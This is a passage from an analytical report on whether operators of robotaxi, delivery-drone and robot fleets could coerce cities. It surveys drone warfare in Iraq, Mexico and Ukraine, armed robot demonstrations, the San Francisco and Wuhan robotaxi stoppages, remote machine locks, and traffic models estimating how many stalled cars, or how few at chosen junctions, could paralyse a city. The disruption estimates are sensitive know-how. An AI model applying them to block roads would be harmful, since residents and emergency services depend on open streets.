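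Collecting information through a fleet becomes coercion only if the company attaches a threat to what it learns. For instance, it could tell a mayor that it would publish her late-night journeys unless she dropped a new fee. But the information might be more useful to the company without any threat. Farrell and Newman expect states to use such information to anticipate their opponents' moves and to negotiate, and a company that knew which officials had been meeting its rivals could do the same.

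### Where a company differs from a state

The biggest difference is that in Farrell and Newman's account, companies build hubs to make money or save costs, and states then use the companies and their hubs for their own ends. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government demanded help from telecommunications companies such as AT&T and gave itself legal powers to obtain records from technology companies. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called the concentration of these companies in the United States "a home game for us". Likewise, a robotaxi fleet might be more useful to a government against its citizens than to the company against the government.

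States also use hubs mainly against foreigners, who have no authority over those states. A company that coerces its own government threatens the body that licenses it and can send police to its depots. The comparison with states works better when the company is foreign and keeps its servers abroad, because the local government can then seize the machines but not the systems that control them. It also works better when the target is a city council, which may have no power over the company's licence.

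A company loses money more directly when it uses a chokepoint, because every car it withdraws stops earning. The threat may also work only once. Farrell and Newman describe how China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States decided to cut off the Chinese company ZTE. A city threatened once could similarly reduce its dependence by licensing a second operator or keeping its buses running.

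Governments can sometimes force a hub to serve a customer it has refused. SWIFT refused to let the French post office, La Poste, join its network, on the grounds that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly, and it had to open its network on equal terms. But competition cases usually take far longer than a company needs to stop a fleet.

A company does have the advantage of speed. The European Union could use SWIFT for formal sanctions only when all its member states agreed, while a chief executive can give an order within hours. Employees, directors or courts might stop the order, but they would have to find out about it first.

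### Four questions

These views and the view that a fleet is an armed force in waiting differ on four factual questions. The table shows the answer each view depends on. Withholding and watching have separate columns because they depend on different things.

| Question | Fleet as armed force | Fleet as weak weapon | Power from withholding service | Power from watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does conversion need visible hardware? | No, or the company can add it unseen | Yes | No, an order is enough | No, the cameras are already there |
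| Can one party command the whole fleet? | Yes, and nobody can refuse | No, or only with many willing staff | Yes, or enough of it to hurt customers who have no substitute | It need not, if it can reach the records |
| Would outsiders notice a change of use? | Not in time | Yes, while there is time to act | It hardly matters, since the company has to make its threat known to the target | No |
| Could the state respond in time? | No | Yes | No, it cannot quickly restore or replace the service | No, it cannot make the company forget |

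The argument that a fleet could serve as an armed force depends on the most assumptions. If no single party can command the fleet, or if the state can respond in time, the fleet is not much of an army, even if the other assumptions hold. Visible hardware would be less of an obstacle if nobody inspected the machines. The sceptics' argument depends on fewer assumptions, but it depends most on a fast response by the state, because the likely targets cannot defend themselves.

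## How civilian drones, robots and vehicles have been turned into weapons

Armed groups, armies and criminals have been turning civilian machines into weapons for about ten years, so there is some evidence on how often the conversion requires visible hardware. The evidence is best for small drones, which have killed very large numbers of people. The evidence on walking robots comes mostly from demonstrations. No delivery or robotaxi company appears to have armed its own fleet and used it on anyone, so it matters what the attackers had that such a company lacks. An attack with an armed drone requires explosives, a pilot and a way of finding the target.

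### Shop-bought drones in Iraq and Mexico

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, was the first armed group to use consumer drones as weapons on a large scale. In October 2016 Kurdish fighters brought down one of its drones, which then exploded, killing two of them and injuring two French soldiers. By early 2017 the group was dropping small bombs on Iraqi troops around Mosul from quadcopters that cost one or two thousand dollars. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations forces, said that about 70 drones flew in one 24-hour period and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The advance soon resumed, and Iraqi forces retook the city that July.

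The group bought only the drones ready-made. It made the munitions in its own workshops, its members flew the drones, and its fighters on the ground knew where the Iraqi troops were.

Mexican cartels began using drones in much the same way around 2020. In April 2021, drones carrying explosives injured two police officers in Aguililla, a town in Michoacán where the Jalisco New Generation Cartel was fighting its rivals. Mexico's defence ministry counted about 260 drone attacks in roughly the first eight months of 2023. In 2024 the army acknowledged that such attacks had killed some of its soldiers, though the cartels still do most of their killing with guns.

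The cartels' use of drones is closer to coercion than the Islamic State's was at Mosul. Cartels make part of their money by extorting farmers and shopkeepers, and bombs dropped from drones have helped drive villagers from their homes. But the cartels had explosives, people willing to use them and a reputation for carrying out threats before they bought drones. A delivery company already has drones but would have to acquire the rest, most of it illegally.

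### Ukraine's millions of drones

Small drones have become the main weapon on both sides of Russia's war in Ukraine. The most common type is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, which a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. It usually carries explosives and blows up when it hits its target.

Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, writes that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPVs a year. (Molloy calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but the two figures make it 900-fold.)

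Estimates of Ukraine's drone production for 2026 have risen during the year, though some count only first-person-view (FPV) drones. In January, deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev said Ukraine planned to make 7 million military drones (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, 2026). By July, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that Ukraine was producing 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). In November, Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million for FPVs alone (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPVs in 2026, but that figure comes from Ukraine's General Staff (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

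None of these figures is an audited count. Despite its title, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is about purchases. It reports that deliveries to the defence ministry had grown to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. A large rise in production is therefore likely, but the article doesn't show that production reached 10 million.

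Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones agree more closely. Molloy attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to drones, and hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026) reports that Latvia's intelligence service put the share at 70–80%. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, of whom drones hit 32,739, or about 71%. The 302,000 in the title is the defence ministry's total up to late October.

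That total may be too high. Officials check each hit on video, but units exchange points earned for confirmed hits for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. In July the US think tank CSIS estimated that Russia had lost 1.4 million soldiers killed, wounded or missing since 2022, and Ukraine about 600,000. 24 Chasa's *Център за анализи* reports this estimate along with a warning from the news agency DPA that nobody can verify such numbers independently. Estimates of the share of losses caused by drones are probably more reliable than the totals, though they may all rest partly on Ukrainian data.

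The drones have changed how soldiers fight. They can find and hit a vehicle up to 20 kilometres from the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Firsov said that assault groups that once had dozens of people now often have only a few. But the Latvian service thought drones made a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side, and expected Western support to decide the war. Pettyjohn reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when Ukraine was making far fewer drones.

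Ukraine's experience is a poor guide to converting civilian drones into weapons, because most of the drones used there were built as weapons. Soldiers also relied heavily on consumer quadcopters such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, and one told Molloy that his childhood hobby had become a main way of destroying infantry. Ukrainian manufacturers have since been replacing the Chinese models with their own.

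The army also created specialist jobs for the people who fly and maintain the drones, added company-sized drone units to its brigades and set up a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to Molloy, drones provide 86% of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive, so an attack often depends on a second aircraft and on the people who watch its video. A delivery company's staff supervise flights to known addresses and have no practice at following a moving vehicle.

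### Hunting civilians in Kherson

Russian forces also use small drones against civilians, which is closer to the threat a hostile fleet might pose to a city. In 2025 drones killed at least 1,376 civilians in the war and wounded at least 10,089, according to Conflict Intelligence Team investigators cited in UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians*. Drones caused over half of the civilian casualties from Russian attacks that year, though slightly under half of the deaths.

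In the Kherson region, Russian drone pilots chase and strike individual people, a practice known as a "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, considers the harm deliberate and part of a wider Russian effort to attack movement behind the front. Any trip outdoors can be fatal, so small drones can frighten a whole population, but these pilots rely on an army to supply explosives and replace the aircraft. It is also unclear what residents could do to make the attacks stop. If they have no way to give in, the attacks are terror rather than coercion.

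If a delivery company's unarmed drones followed people, the fear would probably fade once they learned that nothing happened next.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used 117 cheap drones to attack several air bases deep inside Russia. It had hidden the drones in cargo trucks and had the trucks driven close to the bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those, including long-range bombers that Russia no longer builds.

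The SBU spent about 18 months preparing. It chose the targets and supplied the explosives and the pilots, who flew the drones remotely. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres away, so Ukraine needed ordinary road freight as well as drones to reach them.

The truck drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying, so they had no reason to refuse the delivery. The same would be true of a dispatcher or warehouse worker who didn't know either. A freight company could therefore bring weapons close to a target with an order that looked like any other delivery, though it would still need weapons and someone to load them.

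### A delivery network against a day at the front

In October 2025 Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day, according to Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic warfare for its armed forces. DroneXL (2025), which reports his figure, says it includes bombers as well as drones for intelligence and supply. Molloy gives an average for 2025 of more than 200,000 a month, or roughly 6,700 a day. Use in late 2026 is probably higher, because the army has been receiving far more drones.

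Euromaidan Press puts Ukraine's output in 2025 at 4 million drones or more, which is over 330,000 a month. That is enough to supply 9,000 a day, or about 270,000 a month, and some of those drones also come back and fly again. DroneXL considered 9,000 a day unsustainable because it put Ukraine's output at only 200,000 a month.

Delivery companies publicise how many parcels they have flown more readily than how many aircraft they own. Suppose a large network has 5,000 aircraft, slightly more than the number of driverless cars Waymo had in November 2026. If it lost 9,000 a day, it would run out in about 13 hours.

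That calculation assumes no aircraft returns, but delivery drones are built to make many flights. If the chance of losing an aircraft on each flight is *p*, a fleet of *N* aircraft can make about *N*/*p* flights before losing them all. The table shows the results for a fleet of 5,000, ignoring charging and wear.

| Share of flights on which an aircraft is lost | Flights before the fleet is gone | Time at 9,000 flights a day |
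|---|---|---|
| 100% (every aircraft strikes and is destroyed) | 5,000 | 13 hours |
| 10% | 50,000 | 5 to 6 days |
| 1% | 500,000 | about 8 weeks |

If an army shot at the drones and jammed their signals, losses would be closer to those at the top of the table. A city council can do neither, so a company that only wanted to follow or obstruct people could keep most of its drones for weeks, provided the national government didn't intervene.

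The front is also more than 1,000 kilometres long, so 9,000 drones a day means about nine per kilometre. If the company kept 200 of its aircraft in a city 10 kilometres across, it would have 20 per kilometre, and each could fly several times a day. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, estimates that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPVs a month but needs about 2,500. A company's aircraft in a few large cities might match the number a brigade uses in a month.

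A delivery network makes very few flights compared with the number flown in a war, but they could be dense over one city. The aircraft would still carry no explosives. Spiderweb did serious damage with only 117 drones because its targets were very valuable and stood in the open, and their owner did not expect the attack. For a few attacks on targets like those, the number of aircraft would be a company's smallest obstacle.

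### Robot dogs and the Phantom humanoid

Militaries and arms companies have been showing armed four-legged robots for several years. In October 2021 the US maker Ghost Robotics displayed one with a rifle at an army trade show, and in May 2024 Chinese soldiers brought a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise with Cambodia. Such robots have not been seen much in active combat, according to an interviewee named Frankhauser quoted in Ratopati's *Foundation Robotics Develops 'Phantom' Humanoid Robot for Military and Civilian Use*, which retells a 2026 BBC report.

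Simpler ground robots have seen much more use. Some carry explosives in Ukraine, and the General Staff says the country makes tens of thousands of unmanned ground systems a year. In an early case outside war, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot in July 2016 to deliver an explosive charge that killed a gunman who had shot dead five officers. The robot was an ordinary remote-controlled machine, and the police department supplied the explosive and the operator.

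In February 2026, the start-up Foundation gave Ukraine two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for reconnaissance support near the front, according to a TIME report summarised in Levytska's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (2026). Levytska's article describes a robot that can operate pistols, shotguns and M-16 rifles, but eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reported that the two robots would carry no weapons in Ukraine.

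Foundation called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, according to Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*. The tests focused on logistics in hazardous areas, and the robots did no fighting.

The tests also exposed fairly basic problems. RBC-Ukraine's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2* reports that the MK-1 had a short battery life, could not carry heavy loads and was poorly protected against damp and dust. A robot in the field also needs stronger joints and must be able to get up unaided after a fall. Foundation's next model, the MK2, can carry up to 91 kilograms and keeps out rain and dust. The company plans to begin early production at the start of 2027. In June, the BBC's reporter found Phantom gathering data from simple interactions with its surroundings, according to an account republished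 by Hiru News.

Foundation does want to arm its robots. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, expects to begin testing robots fitted with weapons in 2027, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. He told Koetsier that the first robot into a building has to be "deadly", because enemies will not expose themselves to a docile one. The company says a human should make the final decision on the use of force. Its defence work is still mainly logistics.

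Pathak's plan to build up to 50,000 Phantoms by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely. According to the research firm Omdia, manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, roughly 90% of them from China. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* reports that Foundation also failed to pay its staff on 30 October 2026. The $24 million in Pentagon contracts that helped make it known came largely from a company it had bought and from a research partner.

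According to the same article, Pathak is the company's only board member and owns most of its shares, so nobody there can dismiss him the way Tesla's shareholders could dismiss Musk. He currently controls a few prototypes.

### Vehicles driven into crowds

Terrorists have killed more people with cars and trucks than with any robot, and they did not need to modify the vehicles. In Nice on 14 July 2016, a man drove a rented truck through a crowd and killed 86 people. In New Orleans on 1 January 2025, a man killed 14 people with a rented pickup. Both drivers killed without explosives, and each driver chose his own target.

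A robotaxi has no driver, and its software brakes for people. An order from dispatch would not be enough to make it hit them. The operator would have to write and test different software, which several engineers would probably see.

Even limited automation can hinder an attacker. In December 2016, a man drove a stolen truck into a Christmas market in Berlin. The attack killed 12 people, including the truck's original driver. German news organisations later reported that the truck's automatic braking system had stopped it after 70 or 80 metres. A robotaxi has much better sensors than that truck, but its operator could disable its automatic braking.

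Nobody appears to have used a robotaxi to ram people on purpose. A company's threat to do so would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would ruin the business.

### Makers' promises

In October 2022 six robotics companies, led by Boston Dynamics, promised in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The six also promised not to help others do so and, where possible, to review how customers intended to use the robots. They said they had no objection to the existing technologies governments use for defence and law enforcement. eWeek quotes their warning that armed robots would create "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues".

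None of the six seems to have publicly withdrawn from the pledge, and Ratopati reports that other makers of legged robots still oppose arming them. But it is hard to check whether companies keep the pledge, and a maker cannot fully control a robot after selling it. The armed robot dog in the exercise with Cambodia looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military, which could still be true if the army bought the robot from someone else.

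Early in 2026, humanoid robots from four Chinese start-ups, including Unitree, performed martial arts and displayed weapon skills on a New Year television show. This hardly counts as breaking the pledge, because it was entertainment, but it suggests that associating robots with weapons now causes little embarrassment.

Foundation never had to leave the pledge, because it did not exist until 2024. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a Marine Corps veteran, told NBC Bay Area that his competitors' reluctance had given the company "a clear path". When there are customers for a product, each company that keeps a voluntary promise not to make it leaves more business for any company that will.

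Skydio, a large American maker of police drones, has instead backed away from such limits. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans. EFF, a US digital rights group, concludes that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with its products. That goes a little beyond Bry's answer, because the interviewer had asked only about the military, but his reasoning would apply equally to the police.

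More broadly, EFF complains that whether US police arm their drones depends more on companies' ethics than on law. In 2022, San Francisco barred its police from using robots for deadly force. EFF wants cities to go further and bar police from arming either robots or drones, even with pepper spray, rubber bullets or tasers.

Public anger has sometimes stopped a company when the law did not. The police supplier Axon paused work on taser-armed drones after people objected to its plan to use them against school shooters. But another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, using drones designed to distract, ram and shoot irritants at an attacker. EFF points out that the demonstrations mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins.

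These promises and policies cover weapons. The 2022 letter does not prohibit a company from parking robots across a doorway or withdrawing them from a hospital that depends on them. It also binds robot makers, and a company that operates the robots may never have signed it.

### New hardware, new software or new orders

The cases differ mainly in what someone must change before the machine can do harm. In the table, "new orders" means the existing software could already carry out the orders.

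| Use | What has to change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that carries explosives to a target | Hardware | Combat and crime |
| Robot dog or humanoid with a gun | Hardware and software | Mostly demonstrations |
| Driverless car that rams people | Software | Attacks by human drivers only |
| Drone that crashes into a person | Software, or an order to a pilot if someone can fly it by hand | Demonstrations on mannequins |
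| Truck that brings hidden weapons near a target | Orders, plus weapons from someone else | Operation Spiderweb |
| Car that blocks a gate, or any machine that stops work | Orders, and perhaps new operating limits | No clear case by a fleet operator |

The strongest protection against the deadliest uses of drones is that they require extra hardware, such as explosives. A delivery company has no lawful reason to keep explosives, and it would have to find people willing to obtain and handle them. The police could discover the plan at any of these steps. A rifle on a robot dog is easy to see, and a humanoid with a rifle also needs skills that Phantom has not shown outside demonstrations.

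Ramming is the exception, because it is lethal and needs no added hardware, so an outsider who inspected the car would find no added parts. The operator would have to persuade or deceive its own engineers, and it would struggle to rehearse the attack on public roads. The new software might fail, as Waymo's did in construction zones, though hitting people requires much less precision than avoiding them.

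Blocking and withdrawal are poor ways to hurt anyone directly, but they need no new hardware and little or no new software, so a company that wanted to coerce a city could start using them today.

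## What one command from the operator can do to a whole fleet

An operator can use its fleet for denial by stopping the machines where they are, sending them all to one place, or withdrawing them from service. A company that has sold its machines may also be able to lock out their owners.

Robotaxi fleets have already stopped, crowded together and left the streets, mostly by accident or for safety. These events are good evidence of how much harm an operator could do on purpose, but weaker evidence that a threat would work, because nobody was making a demand.

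### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests left some waiting too long for an answer.

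Reports differ on how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts it at over 1,500, which is more cars than Waymo had there. That figure probably counts stoppages, and one car could stop several times. Frances Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

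A few badly placed cars did the most serious harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

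Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle, describes how the city's streets were cleared of Waymo cars. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire truck. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations Lurie had reported were clear. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

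Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the outage, which is self-serving but plausible, since the lights were out across much of the city. A deliberate stoppage on an ordinary day would therefore probably cause less gridlock per car. But it might last longer, because a hostile operator would not respond to the mayor or send out crews.

Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors in March 2026 that the company could now "communicate to the fleet" in a regionwide outage, so that cars don't need to contact an agent at each dark traffic light. This should prevent another backlog, but it also gives Waymo another way to change the behavior of many cars at once.

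The city had already seen clusters of stalled robotaxis. Fortune (2025) reports that city transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of standstills before the state approved wider robotaxi service. In August 2023, about ten cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped together in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

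On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. The first calls reached the police at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other drivers rear-ended some of them, but the police reported no injuries.

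One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when his car stopped. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. A stopped fleet can therefore trap passengers even when the doors are unlocked.

The cause is still disputed. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop on the spot. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. If they are right, Baidu could have stopped the cars without sending any order, by switching off its servers. Waymo says its cars would look for a place to pull over instead.

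Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường, Trung Quốc dừng cấp phép*, a Vietnamese report, gives a different explanation. It cites unnamed sources who say that Baidu's engineers ordered about 200 cars to stop so that they could collect data. If so, Wuhan would be the clearest example so far of one command halting a fleet. But nobody has confirmed this, and The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) says that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details by late July.

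In June, Chinese officials finished drafting a national standard that would require self-driving cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves. This should prevent stoppages caused by a server failure, but it would not prevent an operator from ordering its cars to stop.

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the day after the accident and did not reopen it until about four months later, ifeng reported on 3 August. The authorities also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide until they had reviewed the industry. A company that stopped its cars on purpose could expect worse consequences, so a city might reasonably doubt a threat to stop them.

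### Too many cars in one place

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and Waymo's cars became part of a traffic jam. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge while idling and blocked traffic for hours. A driverless car uses more power waiting with its computers running than it does parked.

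Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that Waymo had caused much of the disruption. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes his complaint that, according to reports, "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". Police and firefighters need those overrides to move a car without the company's help. The city's own transit agency also apologised for its failures that day.

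Nobody appears to have sent the cars there to cause trouble. An operator could deliberately create the same crowd through ordinary dispatch, by sending many empty cars to the same few streets. This would take longer than stopping the cars where they were, but it would let the operator choose whom to disrupt.

### Leaving the streets

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service twice in November 2026 because of storms. On 18 November it reduced the number of cars on the road, then stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets, and staff took half an hour to move one remotely to the right-hand lane (Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026)). The service resumed the next day, but Waymo paused it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of more rain, and did not say when it would return.

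San Francisco Mayor Lurie thanked Waymo for pausing its service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Threatening to withdraw the cars would put little pressure on a mayor who wants them off the road, at least during a storm. Wuhan also went without its Apollo Go cars for four months, and most of the pressure seems to have fallen on Baidu, which operates them.

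Withdrawing the cars could become a stronger threat as people come to rely on them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from big events could not be a permanent answer, because a janitor has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. Emergency plans should allow for "mass dependence on AVs" (autonomous vehicles), according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre.

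### Machines that will not start

In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in Ukraine. According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, the troops moved some of the machines about 1,100 km to Chechnya, then found they could not use them because someone had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, says the dealer, Agrotek, locked them. The machines' GPS also showed where the thieves had taken them.

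DW points out that CNN's account came from an unnamed source in Melitopol. World Agri-Tech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* (2022) reports that, according to the same source, the thieves appeared to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts. A remotely locked machine can therefore keep some resale value even if it can't be used for a harvest.

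The dealer who locked a stolen combine harvester denied the thief the use of it, but this wasn't coercion, because the dealer apparently asked for nothing in return. Few people would object to that. But a dealer or maker that can lock a thief's machine can probably lock a customer's too. In 2025, a Norwegian bus operator ran tests and found that a Chinese maker could in principle remotely stop the buses it had built.

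Some US car lenders do use remote locks for coercion. They lend to people with poor credit and fit the car with a device that can stop it from starting. By 2014, about two million US cars had such devices, according to press reports. If a borrower misses a payment, the lender disables the car until the borrower pays. This is coercion in Schelling's sense, and it doesn't ruin the lender's business, because the borrower agreed to the device and still owes the money. A borrower who needs the car to get to work also has less choice than most robotaxi riders.

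### How many stalled cars would break up Manhattan?

The stalled cars in San Francisco and Wuhan caused jams but did not split either city into disconnected parts. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many stalled cars would split Manhattan this way. They had hackers in mind, but their model does not depend on why the cars stop, so it can also describe an operator's order.

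The first simulations modeled a three-lane road where some cars, chosen at random, froze and the others could change lanes to get past. In about 85% of the simulations, traffic stopped completely. Whether it stopped depended on the density of frozen cars, largely regardless of how many other cars were on the road. Traffic stops when frozen cars happen to line up across every lane, too close together for another car to weave between them.

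That gave them a formula for the chance *P* that a road is blocked:

*P* = 1 − [1 − *x*^(*n* − 1)]^((*Lρ*)^*n*), where *x* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*)

Here *n* is the number of lanes, *L* the length of the road and *ρ* the number of frozen cars per kilometre of lane. The distance *s* is 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic, and *x* is the chance that two frozen cars in neighbouring lanes are less than *s* apart along the road. Each lane holds *Lρ* frozen cars, so there are (*Lρ*)^*n* possible sets with one car from every lane, and any of them could form a barrier.

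On a two-lane road 1 km long with six frozen cars in each lane, *x* is about 0.028 and there are 36 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is 1 − 0.972^36, or about 64%. Vivek and colleagues round this to 60%. The formula closely matched their simulations, and it also worked when they used the recorded positions of real cars on US roads.

They then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They randomly blocked each street with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions a driver could still reach from which others. At about 13 frozen cars per kilometre of lane, the largest connected piece of the network shrank to roughly the size of the second largest. Above that density, a driver could no longer get to most of the city. That threshold density is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's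 streets, or about 30% of those on the road in medium traffic.

The model makes several assumptions that matter for a robotaxi fleet:

- All the cars stop at the same moment, at random positions, and nobody tows them away.
- Blockages at junctions don't count. Many of the Waymo cars stalled exactly there, where one car can obstruct two streets.
- Every single-lane street closes as soon as the density of frozen cars is above zero, even if no frozen car is on that street.
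- The Manhattan calculation leaves out the queues that build up behind a stalled car.

The model closes single-lane streets and leaves out tow trucks, which makes the city look more fragile than it is. It also leaves out junctions and queues, which has the opposite effect, so the threshold is a rough guide.

The number of cars needed depends on the total length of traffic lanes in the area. The table multiplies that length by 13 and compares the result with the 1,200 cars Waymo had in San Francisco in September 2026.

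| Traffic lanes in the area | Stalled cars at the threshold | Compared with Waymo's San Francisco fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 6,500 | about 5 times as many |
| 1,000 km | 13,000 | about 11 times |
| 2,000 km | 26,000 | about 22 times |
| 4,000 km | 52,000 | about 43 times |

Manhattan has roughly 800 km of streets. If they average two or three lanes, the 2,000 km row is the closest match. Even the 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly wants across all its cities by the end of 2027 would then be too few, and some of them would be charging at any given time.

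A fleet below the threshold does disproportionately little damage, because blocking a two-lane street takes two cars stopped near each other. With 13 frozen cars per kilometre of lane, a 100-metre block with two lanes has a 40% chance of being blocked. If 1,200 cars are spread over 2,000 km of lanes, there are 0.6 per kilometre, and the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

Local disruption can still be severe. Vivek and colleagues found that 2,500 stalled cars left over 95% of Manhattan's street segments open, but one random placement of that many cars closed more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

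They suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks, so that one break-in cannot reach them all. With 20 networks of equal size, hacking one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city. This protects against an operator only if different companies run the networks, because a single company could give the same order on all 20.

### Choosing where the cars stop

An operator knows where its cars are, so it doesn't have to stop them at random. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) examines the effects of blocking the busiest junctions. It takes the start and end points of morning rush-hour trips in Boston from mobile phone records and works out the fastest route for each. One junction carried 10% of the routes, and the busiest 5% of junctions carried almost 80%.

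He then modelled how the jams would spread. Cars queue behind a blockage, and the queue soon reaches the next road and blocks drivers who were not going near the original junction. In the model, stopped cars filled half of Boston's road space within two to four hours. Blocking more than 5% of the junctions didn't speed this up.

The drivers in this model keep to their fastest route, and nobody clears the road. Real drivers would turn around, and navigation apps would send many of them another way, so the jams would probably spread more slowly than Vivek predicts. But a few junctions should still matter far more than the rest, as he argues.

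Blocking chosen junctions also takes far fewer cars than stopping cars at random. During the San Francisco blackout, six Waymo cars blocked one junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. At six cars each, 1,200 cars could block 200 junctions. That might paralyse a large part of a city for an afternoon, although the same number of cars stopped at random could not break up its road network.

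How long the jam lasted would depend on how fast the city could clear the cars. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that dealing with a stalled robotaxi takes about 20 minutes on average, according to GSMinfo. At that rate, 50 crews would need eight hours to clear 1,200 cars. That estimate is probably optimistic, because Cummings was describing stalls that the company was trying to end, and the crews would first have to get through the jam.

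### Who has to agree

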